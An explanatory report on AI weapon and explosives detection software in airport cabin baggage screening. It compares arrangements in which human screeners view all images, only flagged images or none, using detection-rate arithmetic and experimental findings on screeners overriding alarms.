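# Human Review and Standalone Operation of AI Screening in Aviation Security

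## What happens at a checkpoint, and what the choice is

Cabin baggage screening is the inspection of bags that passengers carry onto an aircraft, to keep weapons, explosives and other prohibited items out of the cabin. A scanner X-rays each bag, and a security officer, the screener, looks at the image and either releases the bag or sends it for a search. Airports are now adding software that finds guns, knives and similar items in these images, and regulators and airports have to decide how much of the screener's decision it may take over. The software can mark suspect areas for a screener who still views every image, clear bags without anyone looking at them, or send bags to search without a screener's agreement.

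A checkpoint's concept of operations is the written description of who or what does each step of screening, in which order, and what happens after each result. A very short one would be "A screener views every image, and every bag with an unresolved alarm goes to the search table." Two airports can use the same scanner and software under different concepts of operations, so knowing what equipment an airport has reveals little about who decides what.

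### One bag, from the tray to the passenger

Suppose a passenger arrives with a backpack that holds a laptop, a wash bag, a jumper and a metal pen. At a lane with an older scanner, the passenger usually has to take out the laptop and liquids first. At many lanes with newer scanners they stay inside, but practice varies. IBTimes Australia's *TSA's CT Scanners Now Installed at Hundreds of US Airports in 2026* (2026) reports that travellers in the United States, where the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees checkpoints, have met different liquid rules at different terminals of the same airport.

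The belt carries the tray into a tunnel, where X-rays pass through the bag and a detector measures how much gets through. Dense or thick material lets less through. A beam that enters with intensity I₀ and crosses x centimetres of a material leaves with intensity I = I₀e^(−μx), where μ depends on the material. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (Akcay and Breckon, 2020) explains that modern machines scan at more than one energy because comparing the results gives an estimate of the material's effective atomic number as well as its density. The machine converts these two values into the false colours that the screener sees.

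A conventional X-ray image is flat, so objects along the beam's path overlap, and a pen may appear in the middle of a laptop's circuit board. Some machines help by adding a second view from another angle. *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, from the manufacturer Smiths Detection, describes how a computed tomography (CT) scanner spins around the bag and takes hundreds of images at slightly different angles. A computer builds a three-dimensional image from them, which the screener can turn to look behind the laptop. However, CT shows less fine detail because its spatial resolution is lower than that of a flat X-ray image.

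Software then analyses the scan. Detection usually takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, according to the research centre CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a survey of suppliers for the Swiss aviation authority. The software normally marks anything it finds with a coloured box on the screen. The screener may sit beside the lane or, where the airport processes images centrally, in another room.

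The screener then searches the image and makes a decision. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) lists four reasons this is hard: prohibited items seldom appear, some are much less visible than others, the screener does not know in advance which item to look for, and one bag may hold several. Many objects also look quite different in an X-ray image than they do to the eye, so European rules require at least six hours of image recognition training and testing every six months.

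If the backpack looks harmless, it rolls on to the passenger. Otherwise, the tray leaves the main belt (automated lanes divert it mechanically) and goes to secondary search, typically a swab for traces of explosive and a search by hand. The screener there opens the backpack, finds the pen and gives the bag back. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), a bag must be rejected or screened again if the screener cannot tell whether it contains a prohibited article.

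### Alarms for material and alarms for shape

Two kinds of software may have analysed the backpack on its way through, and they respond to different things.

An explosive detection system (EDS) is a scanner with software that raises an alarm for explosives, based mainly on material properties such as density and effective atomic number. Explosives can take almost any shape, so shape does not help identify them, and the European definition requires detection regardless of the material's shape, position or orientation. An EDS must also raise an alarm when an item in the bag prevents it from detecting explosives, for instance one too dense for the rays to get through. Such an alarm means only that the machine could not examine part of the bag.

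Knives pose the opposite problem. Steel is common in luggage, including trolley case frames, zips and tools, so its presence does not show that a bag contains a knife. A blade differs from a bag support mainly in shape, so automated prohibited items detection (APID) software works mainly from shape. Suppliers call these products APIDS. The software is usually a neural network, a program that the supplier has trained on hundreds or thousands of example images of each type of item. Nearly all the products in CASRA's survey covered guns, knives and other sharp objects, and many also covered ammunition, gun parts and grenades. Because the software relies on shape, harmless objects can cause false alarms. Suppliers reported that a metal pen or an e-cigarette can resemble a folded knife, and that a heavy zip can be mistaken for ammunition.

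The two kinds of software overlap somewhat, since some APID products also respond to very dense areas or to detonators, but neither can replace the other. An EDS alone leaves the search for weapons to the screener, who must then view every image, including those of bags in which the machine has found no explosive. With APID software alone, the screener would still have to look for explosives. European law accordingly allows APID software for cabin baggage only in combination with EDS equipment. Together the two cover most of what the screener was looking for, which makes it possible to consider clearing a cabin bag without a person viewing its image.

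### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any judgement on a bag, by a person or by software, can be right or wrong in two ways, and a few terms distinguish these outcomes.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | A bag with a threat is flagged | An alarm on a bag that holds a pistol |
| Miss | A bag with a threat is not flagged | No alarm on a bag that holds a pistol |
| False alarm | A harmless bag is flagged | An alarm on the backpack with the metal pen |
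| Hit rate | Share of bags containing a threat that are correctly flagged | 9 alarms on 10 bags with knives: 90% |
| False alarm rate | Share of harmless bags that are flagged | 5 alarms on 100 harmless bags: 5% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms caused by a real prohibited item | 500 alarms, 1 of them for a real knife: 0.2% |

Akcay and Breckon use the terms from image recognition research, calling the hit rate the true positive rate, the false alarm rate the false positive rate, and the positive predictive value precision. If TP is the number of hits, FN of misses, FP of false alarms and TN of harmless bags that raise no alarm, the hit rate is TP/(TP + FN), the false alarm rate is FP/(FP + TN) and the positive predictive value is TP/(TP + FP).

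Software can mark the wrong item in a bag that does contain a weapon. Chavaillaz and colleagues included this case in their experiment and called it a "miscue". It counts as a hit when results are scored by bag, even if nobody finds the weapon. A thorough hand search probably would find it, but a screener who checks only the marked item on the screen, sees that it is a pen and cancels the alarm might miss it.

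### Real threats are very rare

The positive predictive value in the table is 0.2% mostly because people seldom carry weapons to a checkpoint, rather than because the software is bad.

If the software has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and one bag in 10,000 contains a weapon, only about one alarm in 560 is real. Out of 100,000 bags, it flags 9 of the 10 that contain a weapon and about 5,000 of the 99,990 that are harmless. If weapons were ten times as common, still only about one alarm in 57 would be real. The weapon frequency is invented for the arithmetic, but the hit and false alarm rates are roughly in line with what suppliers told CASRA: detection rates above 80% and often above 90% for almost all item categories, and false alarm rates below 5% on average. CASRA warns that each supplier used its own test items, so these are rough estimates and do not support comparisons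 between products.

In the same example, about 95,000 bags raise no alarm, and one of them contains a weapon. A bag that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, but so is any bag before it is scanned, so this is little evidence of how well the software works. A program that never raised an alarm would be right about 99,990 of the 100,000 bags. Its accuracy would be 99.99%, against 95% for the software in the example, yet it would miss every weapon. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure for screening, and the hit rate and the false alarm rate have to be read together. CASRA also warns that if software keeps learning during operation, it might learn not to raise alarms, since nearly all bags are harmless. Suppliers in the CASRA survey did not plan to let their software keep learning in this way.

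Rarity affects people as well. A screener may work for a very long time without seeing a real gun, and laboratory studies seldom reproduce this. In the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, half of the images contained a gun or a knife. This is a reasonable way to collect enough data, but it makes weapons far more common than they are on a working shift.

### The two decisions that software could make alone

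Standalone operation means that a software decision is final at that step. The term could refer to either of two decisions, so it is incomplete unless the decision is specified.

One decision is to clear the bag. The software raises no alarm, nobody views the image, and the passenger takes the bag back. An error here is a miss, and nothing at the checkpoint reveals it because the bag leaves without anyone having had a reason to check it.

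The other decision is to send a bag to search. The software raises an alarm and the bag goes to the search table without a screener first inspecting the image and possibly cancelling the alarm. An error here is a false alarm, which delays the passenger by a few minutes and adds work for airport staff. With 5,000 false alarms in 100,000 bags, that work is considerable. But a person opens the bag and discovers the mistake almost at once.

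An airport can let software make either decision without the other. It could let software clear bags but have screeners examine every alarm on the screen before anyone opens a bag. It could also send every bag that raises an alarm straight to a search and have a screener view all the other images. The security risk comes mainly from clearing bags, while sending them to search mainly adds cost and inconvenience. An authority that approves "standalone" software without specifying which decision it may make leaves the more important question unanswered, which is whether the software may clear bags without a screener.

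The phrase "human in the loop" has the same defect. It normally means that a person takes part in a decision that a machine would otherwise make alone, but at a checkpoint it can describe very different arrangements. Frankfurt Airport put APID software into regular operation on more than 50 CT scanners in January 2026. *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, the announcement by the airport's operator, Fraport, stated that checkpoint staff make the final decisions on how to deal with the items that the software detects. Because that statement is about alarms, it fits both a checkpoint where screeners view every image and one where they view only the flagged images.

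The supplier SeeTrue (2026) provides a clearer case. Its announcement of a European certification in January describes alerts that appear on the scanner's own interface for the operator to review, and a concept of operations in which operators see an image only if there is an alarm. These descriptions can both be true, because a human reviews the images of all the bags that the software flags and none of the others, which make up 95% of bags in the example above. When assessing a claim of human review, it therefore helps to ask who, if anyone, looks at a bag in which the software has found nothing.

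### Tired people and unseen misses

Most of the disagreement concerns clearing. Those who favour automation point out that screeners get tired and distracted, and that their performance varies from person to person and hour to hour. Akcay and Breckon cite research in which emotional exhaustion and low job satisfaction harmed manual screening, and other research in which screeners detected significantly fewer threats when laptops stayed in the bags, a problem that CT should ease for people too. Supporters of automation argue that software applies the same standard to every bag at any hour. Smiths Detection adds that software is impartial, reduces the risk from corrupt insiders, and has outperformed human image analysts in trials.

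Smiths Detection sells this software, and it gives no figures for those trials. It also writes that algorithms do not make mistakes. That cannot be right, because in its own answer to CASRA's survey it put the false alarm rate at less than 10%, not at zero. The argument does establish that the software is consistent, which is valuable, but a program can be consistently wrong about a particular kind of item.

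The case for human viewing begins with that possibility. A tired screener may miss a knife that a colleague at the next lane might have caught, but a software fault is present at every lane that runs the same version until the supplier has changed the software and had it certified again. The checkpoint is also unlikely to discover the fault. Suppliers improve their products with feedback from the field, and a false alarm produces feedback whenever a screener opens the bag, but a miss produces none if nobody viewed the bag.

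Defenders of automation fairly point out that human misses are invisible too, because a bag also leaves with its owner when a screener overlooks the knife in it. Human viewing of every image is a second chance to catch what the software missed, and its value depends on how often screeners would catch it. Removing that second look would lose few detections if people and software tend to miss the same items, but more if they miss different ones. Finding out how much their misses overlap requires measuring both on the same bags, under conditions in which threats are rare. Evidence that people tire and the observation that software errors go unseen are not enough to settle the question.

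Regulators have acted before there is complete agreement. In April 2026, Passenger Terminal Today reported that a Smiths Detection product had passed the European Civil Aviation Conference's tests and was approved for workflows in which screeners view only images with alarms. In the United States, the TSA certified software in July that shows its results on the screener's display, according to SeeTrue (2026). Alarm-only viewing, however, was at the field assessment stage at Nashville airport, as SeeTrue (2026) announced in June.

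## How images and alarms are routed

Suppose a passenger arrives at a checkpoint with a forgotten kitchen knife under the laptop in her bag. The lane has a CT scanner, so the laptop stays in the bag. Whether the knife reaches the aircraft depends partly on how well the software and the screener perform. It also depends on the concept of operations, which determines whether the scan goes to a screener, leads straight to a search, or goes to nobody.

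Most of the arrangements that airports use or are considering fall into five types. In all five, every bag passes through the scanner. They differ in who or what can release a bag, and so in which threats can leave the checkpoint without anyone having another chance to find them.

### Arrangements in which a screener views every image

The oldest arrangement is unaided viewing. The scanner produces an unmarked image of each tray, and the screener clears or rejects the tray. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, a 2013 study, still described the final decision as relying on screeners who inspect the images. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that a nearly empty tray needs little searching because the screener can tell at a glance that nothing in it resembles a threat. A full backpack takes longer,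 but many airports allow only 15 seconds per image, according to Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (2022).

The screener can look for the knife by rotating the image or removing the laptop from it. In *Role of Technology in Aviation Security*, TSA officials Gould and Wilson (2023) told Congress that officers can virtually remove a laptop from a CT image to look for signs of tampering. The same function can reveal a knife under the laptop. If the screener recognises the knife, the bag goes to the search table, where an officer takes the knife out. If the screener misses it, the bag goes to the passenger, and no later step at the checkpoint would reveal the mistake.

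Operator assist keeps this flow, but the software first analyses the scan and draws a box around anything it finds. The screener views every image, with or without a box, and must judge the whole image, including everything outside the box. The screener may also cancel an alarm. Smiths Detection's product page *APIDS* describes this as support for image analysts and guidance for less experienced ones.

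With operator assist, the screener might spot the knife in the bag when the software misses it, or the software might mark a blade that the screener would have overlooked. But the screener might also mistake the marked blade for part of the laptop, cancel the alarm and release the bag. The screener makes the final decision whether or not the software raises an alarm, so nobody downstream can catch a threat that the screener releases.

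### Arrangements in which software releases bags

Under alarm-only viewing, the screener sees a bag's image only if the EDS or the APID software raises an alarm. The screener then resolves the alarm on screen by cancelling it or sending the bag to search. Otherwise, the bag goes back to the passenger without its image appearing on a screen. SeeTrue calls its version "image on alarm only".

Alarm-only viewing therefore includes automatic clearing, although suppliers' descriptions tend to concentrate on the images that the screener still sees. Airport Suppliers' *Smiths Detection Secures ECAC Certification for AI‑Driven Cabin Baggage Screening* describes operators who "bypass routine image review and focus only on bags that require intervention". If the software misses a knife, nobody views the image of that bag, even though it requires intervention.

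Under alarm-only viewing, the knife can get through the checkpoint if the software fails to raise an alarm or if the screener cancels the alarm. A screener could still find the knife after the software missed it under operator assist.

An EDS may be certified only for bags from which passengers have removed large electronics or liquids. A screener who views every image would notice a forgotten laptop, but when nobody views the unmarked images, the airport needs another way to catch it. According to CASRA, European airports that want software to clear bags without a person must ensure that every bag meets the conditions of their EDS's certification. One supplier in CASRA's survey already had software that detects large electronics, and others had a solution or were planning one. CT scanners certified to the European standard C3 avoid the problem because laptops and liquids may stay in the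 bag.

The type of tray also matters. Passenger Terminal Today's *Smiths Detection wins ENAC certification for APIDS on Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX* reported in July 2026 that the Italian aviation authority, ENAC, had certified the software for use with two more types of tray, after confirming that detection with them was equivalent to detection with the supplier's own reference tray.

An airport can also take the screener out of alarm resolution. In automatic clearing with direct search, a bag without an alarm goes to the passenger, and a bag with any alarm goes to the search table, where an officer opens it within minutes. The officer may use the marked image as a guide to where to look, but has to examine the bag whatever the image seems to show. Because no screener can wrongly cancel a correct alarm, the only routing error that nobody can catch is a threat that raises no alarm, such as a knife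 the software misses.

The drawback is that officers must search a bag whenever a metal pen or heavy zip sets off a false alarm. Some of those searches may still be useful. If the EDS raises a false alarm on the laptop, an officer who unpacks the bag will probably find the knife underneath, even if the APID software missed it. A screener who looked only at the laptop on the screen and cancelled the alarm would miss the knife.

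Mixed routing handles each alarm according to which software raised it. An explosives alarm from the EDS sends the bag straight to search, while an APID alarm sends the image to a screener, who may cancel it. A bag with no alarm leaves without anyone viewing its image. If a laptop sets off the EDS and a knife in the same bag sets off the APID software, the bag has to go to search, and this rule needs to be explicit in the concept of operations. Otherwise, a screener who cancels the knife alarm might release a bag with an unresolved explosives alarm.

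If only the knife causes an alarm, the bag follows the same path as under alarm-only viewing. A screener looks at the marked blade and either sends the bag to search or wrongly clears it. Nobody can cancel a correct explosives alarm from an image, so the two uncatchable errors in mixed routing are a threat that raises no alarm and a correct weapon alarm that the screener cancels.

| Arrangement | Images that a screener views | Who releases a bag without an alarm | What happens after an alarm | Error that nobody downstream can catch |
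|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided viewing | All, without marks | Screener | No alarms; the screener sends suspicious bags to search | A threat that the screener overlooks |
| Operator assist | All, with marks | Screener | The screener cancels it or sends the bag to search | A threat that the screener overlooks, or a correct alarm that the screener cancels |
| Alarm-only viewing with on-screen resolution | Those with an alarm | Software | The screener cancels it or sends the bag to search | A threat without an alarm, or a correct alarm that the screener cancels |
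| Automatic clearing with direct search | None | Software | The bag goes to search | A threat without an alarm |
| Mixed routing | Those with only an APID alarm | Software | Explosives alarm: search. APID alarm: the screener decides | A threat without an alarm, or a correct weapon alarm that the screener cancels |

The table leaves out mistakes made when searching a bag by hand, where an officer can overlook an item under any of the five arrangements. It also shows each arrangement separately, although airports can combine them. For example, a screener might view every image but have no power to cancel an explosives alarm.

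According to its product page, Smiths Detection offers the same software for operator assistance and, combined with automatic explosives detection, for alarm-only viewing. When CASRA asked suppliers whose systems were already in use how airports handled the alarms, most said staff resolved them on the screen or at the recheck station. One supplier, Pangiam, was running its software in shadow mode, analysing real bags without affecting where they went.

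### What a screener can and cannot judge from an image

Mixed routing makes sense only if screeners judge some alarms better than others. In its undated article *Human-machine interaction in future AvSec screening*, the consultancy Point FWD argues that they do. A screener can check a knife alarm because a knife is recognisable by its shape. An explosives alarm depends mainly on what the object is made of, which a person cannot determine by eye. For this reason, according to the article, many countries do not allow screeners to resolve explosives alarms on screen.

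The screener can easily check the alarm on the kitchen knife because the image contains the evidence needed. The software has marked a long, thin, dense object. The screener rotates the image, sees a blade that tapers to a point and a handle with rivets, and sends the bag to search. If the object were a metal pen, the screener would probably recognise the clip and tip in the image and cancel the alarm.

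If the EDS marks a block of material beside the laptop, the screener can see the block's outline and false colour. The colour shows only a broad group of materials, and the software has already used the underlying measurements in more detail. The block may look like soap, but an explosive may look the same. The checkpoint can get new evidence about the material by swabbing for traces of explosive, but not by looking at the image for longer.

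Screeners can help detect complete bombs. An improvised explosive device is assembled from available parts and has a power source, a triggering device, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually with wires between them. Huegli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-trained screeners detected such devices well because they had learned to recognise the components. Point FWD also saw the detection of complete devices as the key gap in EDS software. Screeners complement the software, which responds to the explosive charge, by recognising the parts around it.

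Looking for other bomb parts near a marked block helps a screener confirm an explosives alarm much more than cancel one. Wires and a detonator next to the block are a good reason to treat the alarm as real. Their absence proves little, because the block could be an explosive without the other parts, or the parts could be hidden. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* notes that guns and knives are typically single objects with well-defined shapes, while improvised devices vary greatly and can closely resemble ordinary electronics. Components inside a laptop are hard to recognize because a laptop normally contains circuits, wires and a battery.

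Some APID alarms are for very dense areas rather than shapes. A screener may be able to resolve such an alarm by rotating the CT image, but if the area remains opaque, there is no shape to judge and the bag has to be opened. A concept of operations that sends APID alarms to a screener therefore needs a separate instruction for this case.

### Resolving alarms on screen or opening the bag

Huegli and colleagues tested what happens when screeners are allowed to cancel explosives alarms. They recruited 100 professional screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 98. Each viewed 384 images, 16 of which showed an improvised explosive device built into a laptop or another electrical item. One group worked without an EDS. The other two saw simulated EDS alarms as red frames, one group with electronics in separate trays and the other with electronics inside bags. The simulated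 EDS marked 12 of the 16 bombs (a 75% hit rate) and 34 images without a bomb (a 9% false alarm rate).

Screeners ignored 42% of the correct alarms when the electronics were in separate trays and 54% when they were in bags. In both groups, the screeners and the EDS together found fewer bombs than the EDS had marked by itself. But the screeners were good at recognising false alarms, and cancelled 87% of them with electronics in trays and 92% with electronics in bags.

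In the group with electronics inside bags, the average screener received correct alarms on 12 bombs and cancelled six or seven of those alarms, along with about 31 of the 34 false alarms. Direct search would have sent all 12 bombs to an officer who would open the bag, but it would also have required searches for those 31 false alarms. The experiment included no bag searches, so it does not show how many of the 12 bombs an officer would have found.

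Huegli and colleagues recommend a form of operator assist in which every bag with an explosives alarm goes to secondary search and the screener cannot overrule the alarm. The screener would still view every image, because screeners found some of the bombs that the EDS had failed to mark. They found 40% of these bombs when the electronics were in trays, but only 18% when the electronics were in bags.

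An earlier experiment had a similar result. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared screening without an EDS, an EDS with on-screen resolution, and an EDS whose alarms led to an automatic decision. The automatic decision gave the best detection but slightly higher false alarm rates, which they considered acceptable for an airport. Schwaninger co-wrote both studies, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between separate research groups would be.

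The argument for on-screen resolution is that it reduces bag searches. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, about one image in 24 contained a bomb, but at an airport almost every explosives alarm is false. At a false alarm rate of 5%, searching every bag that triggers an alarm means opening about 5,000 of every 100,000 bags. If screeners can cancel nine in ten of those alarms on screen, about 500 bags need a search. Point FWD similarly expects on-screen resolution of weapon alarms to reduce queues and intrusive checks.

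Supporters can also question how widely the experimental results apply. Bombs inside electronics are among the hardest things to recognise in an X-ray image, and the screeners had only flat images from two angles. They could not rotate a CT image or remove the laptop from it. Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, concluded that a set protocol for resolving alarms on screen could further improve screeners' detection with three-dimensional images. However, their study covered hold baggage and did not show that screeners with a protocol would cancel few correct alarms in cabin bags.

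For explosives, the argument for direct search seems stronger. An unnecessary search takes minutes, while a wrongly cancelled alarm could put a bomb on an aircraft. Unnecessary searches should also become less frequent as the equipment improves. Huegli and colleagues give false alarm rates of 6% to 20% for EDS equipment with several fixed views, and airports and manufacturers told them in 2020 that CT systems could soon be below 5%. As false alarms fall, on-screen resolution prevents fewer searches, but a wrongly cancelled alarm remains just as harmful.

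Weapon alarms differ because the screener can see what triggered them. The experiment supports this only indirectly. Screeners detected guns and knives in electronics well, but the simulated EDS marked only possible explosives, so Huegli and colleagues could not measure how often screeners cancel a correct knife alarm. Mixed routing depends on that rate being low. An airport considering it would have to measure the rate with its own software and screeners, using small and folded blades as well as kitchen knives.

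### What the screener sees

Every arrangement in which a person makes a decision after an alarm also needs a way to show the alarm. The usual coloured box works well on a flat image. In a CT image, some products in CASRA's survey can also colour the object itself with an overlay of voxels, the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional image. For the kitchen knife, the box would show roughly where to look, and the overlay would show which object inside the box the software had identified. That could help the screener notice when a box surrounds a knife but a charger triggered the alarm.

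An overlay can also hide the surface that the screener needs to inspect, so some suppliers let the screener turn it off. Point FWD warns that several marks can clutter one image and that the interface may need redesigning. Alarms can also extend beyond the image. Neural Guard's product puts a red frame around the entire screen with the word "Alert", and it offers external voice and visual signals. Other suppliers offer an optional sound.

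The software usually has more information than the screener receives. Most products can show the item's category, such as "knife" or "gun", as text or through the colour of the box, but by default they usually reserve it for later reports. A label would tell the screener what to check for, but CASRA points out that more detailed labels are wrong more often. One supplier's software had mistaken mobile phones for power banks. A wrong label matters little if the bag goes straight to search. If the screener resolves the alarm on screen, however, they could see that the object is not what the label says and cancel the alarm, even though the object is prohibited.

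A confidence score indicates how closely an object matches what the software has learned to recognise. Few suppliers displayed it by default. Pangiam said it would run user studies to find out whether the score was helpful. A screener might misread a score of 90% as a 90% chance that the bag contains a knife, although knives are so rare that the actual chance could be far lower.

*AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how APID software for screening airport workers finds shapes in the image, separates them from the surrounding clutter, compares them with known prohibited items and gives each a score. Items that score above a threshold go to a person for review, so the score affects routing even when nobody sees it. If the airport or supplier lowers the threshold, the software finds more knives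 and raises more false alarms.

Under operator assist, that threshold determines only which objects get a box, and the screener still sees the rest, but under alarm-only viewing it determines which bags nobody looks at. A threshold that suppliers chose to limit distracting boxes may therefore be unsuitable for clearing bags, even though the software is otherwise identical.

Holden and colleagues also describe ways for software to show the basis of an alarm, such as a heat map over the parts of the image that influenced the result. Some emerging systems let staff type a question about why the software flagged a bag. Such explanations might help a screener reject a false alarm caused by a pen, but they cannot help with a bag that raised no alarm if screeners never see its image.

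Mixed routing also requires the display to show which software raised each alarm, because the screener is allowed to cancel one kind and not the other. If identical red boxes marked the knife and the laptop battery, the screener would have to guess which rule applies to each.

### Where the software runs

Some suppliers install APID software directly on the scanner. In CASRA's survey, the CT scanner makers IDSS and Leidos did this with their own machines, and scanner manufacturers generally offered their software only for their own brands. Software running on the scanner can access the full scan and show its marks on the normal display.

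Other products run on a separate computer. With a flat X-ray machine, this computer typically sits on the cable between the scanner and the monitor. It captures the picture, analyses it and adds a box before the screener sees it. An airport can add the computer to an old machine without changing the machine, and one supplier said that connecting it takes only minutes. But the software has to work from the finished picture. Neural Guard's product captured a colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, much like a frame of video.

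That position on the cable is enough for operator assist, where the software only has to draw on the image. For alarm-only viewing, the result must also reach the system that moves the trays, so that a bag without an alarm can leave without a screener seeing its image. That system also needs a rule for when no result arrives. The safe default is to send the image to a screener. A concept of operations that releases the tray after a lost connection would clear the bag with the knife before software or a person had checked it.

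Software from another company needs a CT scanner's three-dimensional data, and several suppliers favoured DICOS, a common format for exchanging it. SeeTrue announced in July 2026 that its software connects to existing CT scanners, shows its results on the scanner's own interface and can be ready for use within hours. Gould and Wilson described open architecture, in which common standards let any supplier provide detection software or a user interface, as the basis for future TSA purchases. The EDS, the APID software and the display could then come from three different companies, and someone would have to make sure that an explosives alarm passing through all three is still identified as one at the search table.

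The software can also run on a central server that receives images from many lanes. Neural Guard, SeeTrue and Pangiam offered this option, according to CASRA's survey, and Neural Guard also had a cloud version. A central server suits airports where screeners already view images away from the lane, such as Malta's, which uses a control room, according to Passenger Terminal Today. The server can send each marked image to any available screener and apply the same version of the software everywhere. But one wrong setting on the server, such as a threshold that is too high for knives, affects every connected lane.

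## How detection and workload follow from the arrangement

Five proportions are enough to compare how many threats each arrangement stops. Two describe the software and three describe the screener:

- d is the software's hit rate.
- f is the software's false alarm rate.
- h1 is the share of correctly marked threats that the screener sends to search under operator assist.
- h0 is the share of the software's misses that the screener finds under operator assist.
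- r is the share of correctly marked threats that the screener sends to search under alarm-only viewing.

Both h1 and r concern a screener judging a marked threat. They have separate symbols because the screener may judge differently after a shift spent viewing every image than after one spent viewing only alarms.

Under operator assist, a threat can reach the search table in two ways. The software marks it and the screener agrees, which happens to a share d·h1 of all threats. Or the software misses it and the screener finds it anyway, which adds (1 − d)·h0. Under alarm-only viewing the second way does not exist. The shares of threats that the checkpoint stops are therefore:

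Operator assist: d·h1 + (1 − d)·h0

Alarm-only viewing: d·r

Both formulas assume that the officer at the search table finds the item. Operator assist stops more threats when d·h1 + (1 − d)·h0 > d·r. Subtracting d·h1 from both sides and dividing by 1 − d gives:

h0 > d(r − h1)/(1 − d)

If screeners judge marked threats equally well in both arrangements, r equals h1 and the right-hand side is zero. Operator assist then detects more threats as long as screeners find any of the software's misses. Alarm-only viewing can detect more only if r is higher than h1, for example because a screener with fewer images has more time and attention for each.

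A small difference between r and h1 matters more as the software improves, because d/(1 − d) multiplies it. That factor is 4 when d is 0.80, 9 when d is 0.90 and 99 when d is 0.99. If the software finds 99% of threats and r is one percentage point higher than h1, screeners would have to find 99% of the software's misses for operator assist to break even. But the choice also matters less at that level, since the software misses only one threat in a hundred.

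### A worked case with invented numbers

Suppose 10,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 10 of them contain a prohibited item. The software has d = 0.90 and f = 0.05. It raises an alarm on 9 of the 10 bags with an item and on about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about 509 images have an alarm. All of these numbers are invented, as are the two sets of values for the screener:

- In the first set, h1 and r are both 0.95 and h0 is 0.60.
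- In the second set, h1 is 0.93, h0 is 0.30 and r is 0.98.

| Arrangement | Share of threats stopped | First set | Second set | Images viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator assist | d·h1 + (1 − d)·h0 | 0.915 | 0.867 | 10,000 |
| Alarm-only viewing | d·r | 0.855 | 0.882 | 509 |
| Automatic clearing with direct search | d | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Screener views every image, every alarm leads to a search | d + (1 − d)·h0 | 0.960 | 0.930 | 10,000 |

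Operator assist detects more prohibited items than alarm-only viewing in the first set, but fewer in the second. Over a million bags with 1,000 prohibited items, operator assist would miss 85 items and alarm-only viewing 145 in the first set, compared with 133 and 118 in the second. For operator assist to detect more in the second set, h0 would have to exceed 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, but it is 0.30.

The arrangement in the last row, which Huegli and colleagues recommended for explosives alarms, does best in both sets. But it requires officers to search all 509 bags with an alarm, plus any others that the screener rejects.

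Viewing only the images with an alarm saves a lot of time. *Analysis of Airport Security Screening Checkpoints using Queuing Networks* (Dorton, 2011) used airport data in which screening a bag took about seven seconds on average. At that speed, viewing 10,000 images takes more than 19 hours, and viewing the 509 with an alarm takes about one hour. Images with an alarm probably take longer, but even at 15 seconds each, the 509 would take only about two hours.

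Few alarms are real in any of these arrangements. If p is the share of bags with a prohibited item, the positive predictive value is p·d/(p·d + (1 − p)·f). Here it is 9 out of 509, or under 2%. Such a low value is a problem for on-screen alarm resolution. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) reports an experiment in which screeners' compliance rose and fell with the positive predictive value, and recommends clear instructions to search every bag with an explosives alarm when that value is below 50%. To reach 50% in the worked case, the software would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%, or one false alarm in 1,100 harmless bags. No software described so far comes close to that rate, so an airport following this advice would search every bag with an explosives alarm.

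Screeners may see a higher share of correct alarms than real threats alone would produce, because airports insert artificial threats. CASRA estimates that threat image projection and covert tests raise the share of images with simulated explosives to 1–2%. If the software alarmed on those images as often as on real threats, the positive predictive value would be about 15% when they make up 1% of images and 27% when they make up 2%. Projecting threats without matching alarms would not raise it.

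### Why screeners may miss what the software missed

A screener's hit rate on threats that the software missed, h0, is lower than the screener's ordinary hit rate because some threats are hard for both software and people to detect. A knife that lies edge-on behind a charger is one example, and such knives make up a larger share of the software's misses than of all threats. If screeners find 78% of threats by themselves, they would find 78% of the software's misses only if the two kinds of miss were independent.

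This effect can be strong. In a second invented example, 80% of threats are easy and 20% are hard. The software finds 98% of the easy ones and 58% of the hard ones, for an overall hit rate of 90%. Screeners find 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, for an overall hit rate of 78%. Of every 1,000 threats, the software misses 16 easy ones and 84 hard ones. Screeners find about 14 of those 16 and 25 of those 84, so h0 is only about 0.40.

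The low h0 comes entirely from mixing the groups, not from a careless screener, because people and software err independently within each group. If every alarm led to a search, the checkpoint would miss about 60 threats in 1,000, compared with the 22 predicted by assuming independence overall.

How often screeners and real software miss the same threats is less clear. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners found far fewer of the unmarked bombs when electronics stayed in bags, so h0 fell as the images became harder to read. But image experts had placed the alarm frames by hand, and real software might have caught some of the bombs they left unmarked. The experiment therefore cannot measure the overlap.

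The experiment in CASRA's newsletter gives a more encouraging figure for complete bombs. In one condition, the simulated EDS marked only 21% of them, but screeners and EDS together found at least 79%. Even if the screeners accepted every correct alarm, they must have found about 73% of the unmarked bombs themselves. The same screeners had more trouble with bare explosives, which have no other bomb parts around them.

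This fits a more general account of when a person adds something to software. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of extra information as the improvement it allows over the best decisions someone could make without it. If R(D) is the best expected payoff from the software's decisions alone, and R(D, V) is the best expected payoff from them together with the screener's judgement, the screener can add at most R(D, V) − R(D). This difference is zero when the screener's judgement only repeats what is already in the software's result.

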